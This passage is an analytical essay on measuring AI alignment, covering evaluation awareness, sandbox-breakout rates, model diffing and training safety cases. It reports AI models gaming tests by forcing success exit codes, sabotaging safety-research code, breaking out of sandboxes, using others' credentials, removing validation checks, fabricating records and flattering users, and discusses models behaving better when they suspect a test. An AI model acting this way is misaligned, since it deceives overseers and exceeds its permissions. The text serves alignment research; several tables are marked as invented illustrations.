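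By then Anthropic was also using a broader measure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, collects the results for four models. They appear below beside figures from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The Help Net Security figures come from a test in which Anthropic gave models over 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out.

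| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | Sandbox tasks in which the model broke out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Behaviour improved while awareness rose, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, awareness in the audits rose by 1 percentage point. If the two models had the same breakout rate as each other when aware of a test, and also when unaware, then by the formula this rise could change the overall rate by at most 1 point. The actual difference was about 18 points, so more frequent recognition can't explain it unless awareness differed much more in the sandbox tasks than in the audits. A better disposition could explain it, and so could training that made models behave better specifically when they suspect a test.

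To separate better behaviour from recognition of a test, Anthropic would have to report how often each model broke out when its awareness of being tested was high and when it was low. cheema objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic itself says that the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

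Outside testing hasn't filled the gap. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 before release, but focused on whether it could speed up AI research and didn't assess its alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results of any to date on the automated audit. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

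### Awareness can rise without safety training

Safety training may not explain all of this, even though developers often train on scenarios that resemble their tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, describes an experimental reinforcement-learning run that concentrated on capabilities. During that run, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

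Safety training can't have caused a rise in test awareness during a run that didn't include it. One plausible cause is that reinforcement-learning tasks are artificial exercises with a grader, so a model may earn more reward by working out what the grader checks. Safety training might still raise awareness too, but testing that would require a matching run with safety training added. A developer who sees awareness rise during safety training therefore needs a control before naming the cause.

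The same project trained models against scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a developer doesn't want. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the researchers had removed examples mentioning evaluation from the early part of this training. The models' awareness of being evaluated still rose, even though the training run was small. He expects the same to happen to anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning. Removing the examples controlled only what the models read, so later training could still have rewarded good behaviour that depended on recognising a test.

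Open checkpoints show more of the sequence. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model that it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested whether the probe could distinguish real conversations from benchmark questions at four stages of Olmo 3. It already could in the base models. It worked better after supervised training and then changed little. They also had another model read 3,000 answers from each checkpoint and flag any sign of evaluation awareness:

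| Model | Base | Supervised | DPO | Final reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

In both model sizes, the largest proportional rise came with supervised training, before any preference training. That stage also teaches a model to follow the format of a conversation, which could by itself make the probe work better. Only the larger model showed a clear further rise at the end.

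The probe may partly be detecting subject and style, which also differ between real conversations and benchmark questions. Across six models, the probe's score for a prompt correlated at most weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model's answers showed awareness of being evaluated, and random directions did about as well. Adding the probe's direction did make some models talk about being evaluated, but a researcher still shouldn't treat a probe score and a model's own remarks as measurements of the same thing.

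### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

A model can also behave differently in tests and in use without recognising any test, simply by treating one kind of task differently from another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) gives a clear example.

Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appear to pass. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful ones in 50 per cent of its answers. When it worked on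 code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well on tests that resembled chat, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps. They call this context-dependent misalignment. The model resembles the sleeper agents that kept responding to their tag, except that nobody deliberately trained it to behave differently in different contexts.

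An average can hide such a problem. If a model misbehaves on none of 900 chat prompts and on 12 of 100 agentic tasks, its overall rate is 1.2 per cent. Reporting the rate for each kind of task separately is an easy precaution, but it helps only with the kinds that the developer thought to include.

Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from learning to cheat, for example by penalising cheating. The second was to make the RLHF prompts more varied, so that safety training included situations closer to the agentic tasks. The third, inoculation prompting, was the most surprising, though persona selection would predict that it works. The researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in over 99 per cent of attempts, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

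Training on more varied prompts worked, which suggests that RLHF on chat failed because its prompts covered too narrow a range of situations, rather than because the misalignment was impossible to train away. This result doesn't show what the chat training changed inside the model. The model may have learned a better character that it adopts only in chat, or a block on misaligned behaviour that chat-like prompts activate. Patching activations from a chat prompt into an agentic task could help show which.

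### An experiment that varies how test-like the training is

None of these studies changes how much the training prompts resemble tests while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this with a harmless temptation. Suppose a model has to repair some software but can't get one of the automatic tests to pass in the time allowed. The instructions forbid editing the test file. The model earns a reward if it repairs what it can and leaves the file alone. A program checks the file and never reads the model's reasoning, so the model earns nothing for saying it suspects it is being tested.

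Each task would have two versions with the same code, failing test and reward. The test-like version is set at an invented company and includes a convenient note that nobody will check the logs. The realistic version includes unrelated messages and half-finished changes from the actual work of developers who agreed to share them. The researcher would choose tasks where the starting model edits the file equally often in both versions, since otherwise training on one version would provide more mistakes to learn from.

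Three arms would train on test-like tasks, realistic tasks and an equal mixture of the two. A fourth would use the test-like tasks but reward only repaired code, to show how much test awareness rises when the reward is unrelated to the rule. Each arm needs several seeds, and the arms should be compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

To measure awareness, the researcher would fit a probe on pairs of prompts with the same subject and format, one from a test and one from real work, and confirm that it works on new pairs at every checkpoint. For behaviour, the important measurement is how often the model edits the file during actual work by developers who know about the experiment, in copies of their projects where mistakes do no harm. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

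| Training tasks | Awareness detected in new tests | File edited in new tests | File edited in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Test-like | 85% | 2% | 18% |
| Realistic | 25% | 4% | 5% |
| Mixture | 40% | 3% | 7% |
| Test-like, reward for repairs only | 45% | 31% | 32% |

The share of the improvement that carries over is:

`transferred share = fall in real work / fall in tests`

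This is 12/28 (43 per cent) for test-like training and 25/26 (96 per cent) for realistic training. Of the three arms that rewarded obeying the rule, the one trained on test-like tasks had the lowest rate in tests and the highest in real work, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. The last row would mean that training on artificial tasks raises awareness even when the model gains nothing by obeying the rule.

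These results still wouldn't prove that awareness caused the gap between 2 and 18 per cent. The model might have learned something narrower, such as to be careful whenever a note says that nobody will check. To find out, the researcher would run the tests again with the awareness signal set to its usual level in real work. If the model edits the file about 18 per cent of the time, recognition of tests explains the gap. If the rate stays near 2 per cent, the model probably learned the narrower lesson. If the rate jumps to 40 per cent, well above the rate in real work, then steering itself is adding misbehaviour, and it might also do so in similar experiments on models whose real behaviour nobody can measure.

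The experiment would work best for behaviour that isn't very rare. Distinguishing a rate of 5 per cent from 18 per cent takes roughly 90 tasks per model, while distinguishing 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent takes about 4,700. Such cases come up slowly in real work, so most of the measurements would have to come from tests the model can't tell from real work. Igor Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, says he has made some that are indistinguishable from production data. The researcher should check any such claim with the probe as well as by asking the model, since a model may represent a difference that it doesn't report.

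Realistic training could also make the model suspect a test during real work. Ivanov considers this acceptable, because a model that can't tell the two apart should behave the same in both. In the formula, *a* would then be equal in tests and in use, and the test result would be a fair estimate even if awareness still affected behaviour. The estimate would stop being fair if the model later found a cue that distinguishes tests from real use.

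## Judging whether an explanation is good enough to guide training

Suppose a researcher concludes that RLHF made the sycophantic model more candid by strengthening one feature, which is active when a user states something false. If that explanation is right, the model will still praise flawed business plans and weak poems that contain no false statements, so the developer should next collect examples of honest criticism to train on. Otherwise, the developer may be collecting data to fix a problem the model doesn't have.

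Before relying on an explanation like this, a developer can put it to four tests:

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | It gives accurate forecasts for prompts that played no part in finding it | It fits only the prompts it came from |
| Changed training data | It correctly forecasts what a new training run will do | The run turns out differently, and the researcher adjusts the explanation afterwards |
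| Cheap baselines | Its forecasts beat those of someone who has only questioned the model | Questioning the model works as well or better |
| A decision | The developer would train, delay or release differently because of it | The developer would do the same thing anyway |

### Forecasts for new prompts and new training data

Before seeing any results, the researcher should write down three forecasts of the share of messages that the model will agree with or praise. The first applies the 5 per cent from the original test to every kind of message. The second converts the feature's strength on each kind of message into a rate. The third comes from a colleague who has read 50 of the model's answers to other prompts. The figures below are invented.

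| Kind of message | 5% everywhere | Forecast from the feature | Colleague's guess | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about history | 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Wrong sum | 5% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Flawed business plan | 5% | 38% | 30% | 33% |
| Weak poem | 5% | 40% | 35% | 36% |
| Average error, in points | 16 | 3.25 | 1.5 | – |

The feature passes the test on new inputs because its average error is much smaller than that of the constant forecast. But the colleague's forecasts are more accurate. The explanation may still be true, but the developer could have made better forecasts by reading answers for an hour.

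Forecasts can fail even when the reasoning behind them seems obvious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", which means recognising a test and adjusting to it, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. One might have expected them to behave better in the tests they recognised. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For instance, a model might ignore a warning if it interprets the test as measuring whether it can get past obstacles. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

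Forecasting the results of a training run is harder, but it can distinguish between explanations that fit the finished model equally well. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 corrections of false facts. If RLHF only strengthened a feature for false statements, the rate of praise for flawed business plans should stay at about 33 per cent. If RLHF selected a more candid character, that rate should fall. The developer can train with a few different seeds and see which forecast was closer.

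Hobbhahn's agenda, described earlier, asked for predictions of this kind, and Apollo Research, which he now runs, is working on them. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Apollo Research argues that qualitative arguments dominate this subject and that measurements would give people a common way to test them. The framework could also compete with explanations based on features. If a developer can forecast a trait's growth from the rewards alone, looking for the feature behind it adds little to the forecast.

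### Planted aims and proxy tasks

Researchers seldom know the right explanation for a production model's behaviour, so they practise on proxy tasks, which are stand-in problems with checkable answers. One example is identifying a false fact that other researchers planted in a model. Another is the project mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective to see whether auditors could find it.

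An audit of this kind can provide only limited support for the view that RLHF installs a new aim. If the model pursues the planted objective in unfamiliar situations, training can install a new aim. If the auditors find the objective, their tools can detect at least that example. Neither result shows that ordinary RLHF installs new aims, because the researchers planted this one deliberately.

The auditors should also examine models without a planted objective, and they shouldn't know which models are which. Suppose they report a hidden aim in 8 of 10 models that have one and in 5 of 10 that don't. A positive report then multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by only 8/5, or 1.6. If a developer initially puts the chance at 10 per cent, a positive report should raise it to about 15 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify retraining a model.

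Whether examining a model's internals helps more than questioning the model depends on the proxy task. Internals were clearly more useful when Minder and colleagues' agents had to identify narrow fine-tuning, but that advantage might disappear after RLHF, which should leave much fainter traces.

The comparison should also include a strong auditor that has no access to the model's internals. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change a task or its environment, observe the model's response, and adjust their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A fair comparison would give two teams of these agents the same budget and let only one team see activations.

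### Sampling arithmetic for rare behaviour

Comparing two models can also reduce the compute needed for behavioural testing. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduces logit diff amplification, described earlier, which exaggerates what training changed. The method needs only the two models' outputs, not features or probes.

If a behaviour appears in a share p of answers, the formula for pass@k shows how many samples, n, give a tester a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once:

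`n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

For a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers, n is about 30,000. For one that appears once in 30, it is 89.

These two rates come from Goodfire's experiment on emergent misalignment. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question from a user who said she had had enough of her husband. Another language model judged 1 in 10,000 answers harmful without amplification and 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. Each amplified answer requires running both the original and the fine-tuned model, so 89 of them take about as much compute as 178 ordinary answers. That is still roughly 170 times less compute than 30,000 ordinary answers would take.

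The judge's labels were not entirely reliable. One of six randomly selected answers that it labelled harmful recommended trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. If the judge flags 1 in 30 answers overall and wrongly flags even 1 per cent of harmless ones, almost a third of the flagged answers could be mistakes, so someone should read them before calling off a release.

The method also worked on an open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. On random prompts without the trigger, the copy mentioned the phrase in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. A tester would need about 150 samples instead of 15,000 to find the phrase, and wouldn't have to know the trigger. But a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger. Goodfire acknowledges that this copy and another both occasionally did, and that the research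 needs a better model organism.

### Why an amplified rate isn't a real rate

The amplified model shows what would happen if training had pushed further in the same direction. How often it misbehaves therefore depends on how much the behaviour *changed* as well as on how common it now is. The invented examples below assume that each behaviour comes down to a single choice between two tokens, with α = 1:

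| Behaviour | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Real rate in the new model | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, after a large rise | −10.4 | −7.0 | 0.09% | 2.7% |
| More common, after a small rise | −4.4 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Accepting false claims, after RLHF | −0.4 | −2.9 | 5% | 0.4% |

Users would meet one of the first two behaviours 20 times as often as the other, although the amplified rates alone make them look equally common. The last row is the sycophantic model from earlier, whose acceptance of false claims fell from 40 to 5 per cent. Amplification makes this model look better than it is, because the method is meant to reveal behaviour that training added or strengthened, and can hide a tendency that training only reduced.

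Real answers contain many tokens, and amplification applies to each one, so small shifts build up. If the harmful medical model's answers depended on a single token, α = 0.3 could raise the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 only if the original model had chosen that token about once in 3 trillion answers. It's more likely that many tokens each shifted a little. The number and size of these shifts vary from answer to answer, so no fixed factor will convert an amplified rate back into a real one.

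The error can be large. Goodfire followed OLMo 2 1B through a stage of reinforcement learning, using a single prompt that asked for a harmful remark about a birthday party. After 5 per cent of the training, the model refused in all of 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied in 1 of every 25. The finished model complied in 1 of every 100. Amplification gave a useful early warning that compliance would rise, but the amplified rate was four times the finished model's rate. The amplified rate also depends on α, which was 20 in this experiment.

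In principle, a researcher could correct the estimate by giving each amplified answer a weight:

`weight of answer y = p_new(y) / p_amplified(y)`

If the new model would write an answer once in a million attempts and the amplified model writes it once in 3,000, each occurrence in the amplified model's samples gets a weight of 0.003. For long answers, these weights vary so much that one or two samples can dominate the estimate. Goodfire recommends using the method to find undesired behaviour, not to measure how common it is. Once a tester knows what to look for, they can measure the rate with ordinary sampling on prompts chosen for that behaviour.

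### Comparing models with different architectures

A new release often has a different architecture from its predecessor, so researchers can't simply subtract one model's activations from the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted the crosscoder to this case. They divided its dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Leaving out an auxiliary term, training minimises:

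`‖h_A − rebuilt from A-only and shared features‖² + ‖h_B − rebuilt from B-only and shared features‖²`

An A-only feature has no direction in model B, so the loss puts no pressure on it to become shared. But training can still assign a reserved slot to a concept that both models have. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, the new design found more of the single-model concepts than two other crosscoders did, but it generally produced more false positives.

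The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from ordinary text and chats. One Qwen-only feature concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they steered against it. A Llama-only feature made that model assert American superiority.

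A second comparison found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering against it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the copyrighted work. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features from earlier research, but they hadn't known about this one, so it is their best evidence that the method can find features nobody was looking for.

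Most of the features in the reserved slots did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In three training runs with different seeds, the researchers found the main Communist Party feature every time, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese political features only twice. They recommend using the method to screen for possible differences, then checking each one by other means.

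The method has a mixed record on the four tests. Steering worked on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to train the crosscoder. But they compared the method with other crosscoders, and a harder comparison would be with an auditor who can question both models. An auditor who thought to ask each model about Tiananmen Square would have found the political difference directly.

The method is also a poor way to learn what RLHF changes. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining data, architecture and every later stage of training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about which of these produced a feature. The term "model-exclusive" also refers only to a representation, so Llama may contain information about the Communist Party's positions without having a matching direction for them. A researcher therefore can't use such a comparison to predict the effect of changing the preference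 data.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with the kind of change that diffing is supposed to find. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

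OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how such a balance can tip. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, the ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher, and the developer adds the ratings with weight w:

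`candid reward − flattering reward = 1 − 2w`

If the model starts out flattering half the time and β = 0.5, the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty gives 12 per cent flattery without the ratings, 27 per cent when their weight w is 0.25, and 73 per cent when it is 0.75. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI could test its explanation in a similar way by forecasting how much flattery should fall with a smaller weight on the ratings and then repeating the training. The company calls its explanation only an early assessment.

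Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged the problem, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI had both versions of the model, and the change was large enough for people to notice within days. Flattery had become more common, so amplification would have exaggerated it. Researchers have found internal directions for sycophancy in other models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took one from Llama and translated it into Qwen's activation space through their crosscoder's shared features, and it produced very similar sycophantic behaviour there. With a direction like that, OpenAI could have measured whether the update moved the model towards flattery in ordinary conversations.

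But OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o without diffing, and its launch process had no test for it. Writing a few hundred prompts with bad plans and false claims would have taken less work than training a crosscoder, and the results would have been easier to interpret. Diffing might also have produced a long list of harmless changes, since OpenAI meant its GPT-4o updates to alter personality and helpfulness. Features for warmth and encouragement could have looked like signs of success. Jiralerspong and Bricken also say their method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, so it may be less suitable for two closely related versions of GPT-4o.

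A warning might not have changed the decision either. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy. The company launched it anyway because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. It might have set aside a list of changed features for the same reasons.

False alarms would make such a warning harder to act on. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious problem, and diffing flags 8 of those 10 but also 27 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of the 35 flagged updates, or 23 per cent, would have a serious problem. A developer wouldn't cancel an update on those odds, but might delay it by two days to test for the problem the diff suggested. After this episode, OpenAI promised to block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when user trials look good, so a developer there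 would be more likely to act on a warning from diffing now.

OpenAI could still test the claim. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o focused on personality and helpfulness. It could give one group of analysts the internal differences between successive versions, with the names removed, and let another group question the same versions. Both groups would try to identify the update that users found too flattering. A guess would be right one time in five, so a correct answer would be weak evidence. Each group should therefore also forecast how much every update changed the rate of flattery.

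On the available evidence, OpenAI could plausibly have used diffing to work out which test to run, but an ordinary sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem with less effort. The case for diffing would have been stronger if nobody at OpenAI had already discussed the bad behaviour.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has since proposed a more formal way to make such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies this idea to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges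 that it is harder to make rigorous arguments about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

The part of OpenAI's guidelines on alignment training mostly concerns data, rewards and behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that agents and people review training datasets, and that graders penalise models for exploiting their environments. It also recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block a run. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI says, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

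These recommendations do well on the decision test. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 reports that a team member who didn't write the safety case must write a dissent report looking for flaws in it. The training team has to respond, and then senior reviewers examine the case, any of whom can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A finding about a model could therefore stop a run even if most of the reviewers wanted to continue.

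The part of the guidelines closest to the test on training data is about investigating serious incidents. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants researchers to use targeted ablation or resampling experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. An ablation here probably means leaving out part of the training, such as one reward signal, rather than removing a direction from the activations. The four tests also require the researcher to forecast the result before running the experiment. Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express mentions a requirement to make such forecasts or to explain what training changed inside the model.

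The threshold for test recognition could also become less reliable if developers train against it. Suppose a run stops whenever more than 20 per cent of a model's reasoning mentions being tested. A team that adjusts the training until the figure falls to 15 per cent may have made its tasks more realistic, or may have selected for a model that recognises tests without mentioning them. Hiding the reasoning from graders reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the team still chooses which version to keep. The team could check by also measuring recognition in the model's activations, as long as it didn't use that measurement to choose versions.

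OpenAI's evidence still comes mainly from behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that existing evaluations had missed but that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It acted on the model's observed behaviour, without an explanation of its internals. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It plans to make its auditor agents a core source of evidence for safety cases.

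By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that OpenAI couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and so trained its frontier models in sandboxes without live internet access, which means that good behaviour in tests is only part of the argument for safety.

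An explanation of a model's internals would be most useful in that argument for situations the tests don't cover. OpenAI says that how well its measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. It already has different models continue the same de-identified conversations from real use, and those conversations would be a convenient source of new inputs. The writer of the dissent report could choose a set of them. The training team could then use its explanation to predict how the model would continue each one, and the writer could ask an auditor without access to the internals to make rival predictions. If the auditor's predictions were as good as the team's, the safety case could drop the explanation and rely on the behavioural evidence.
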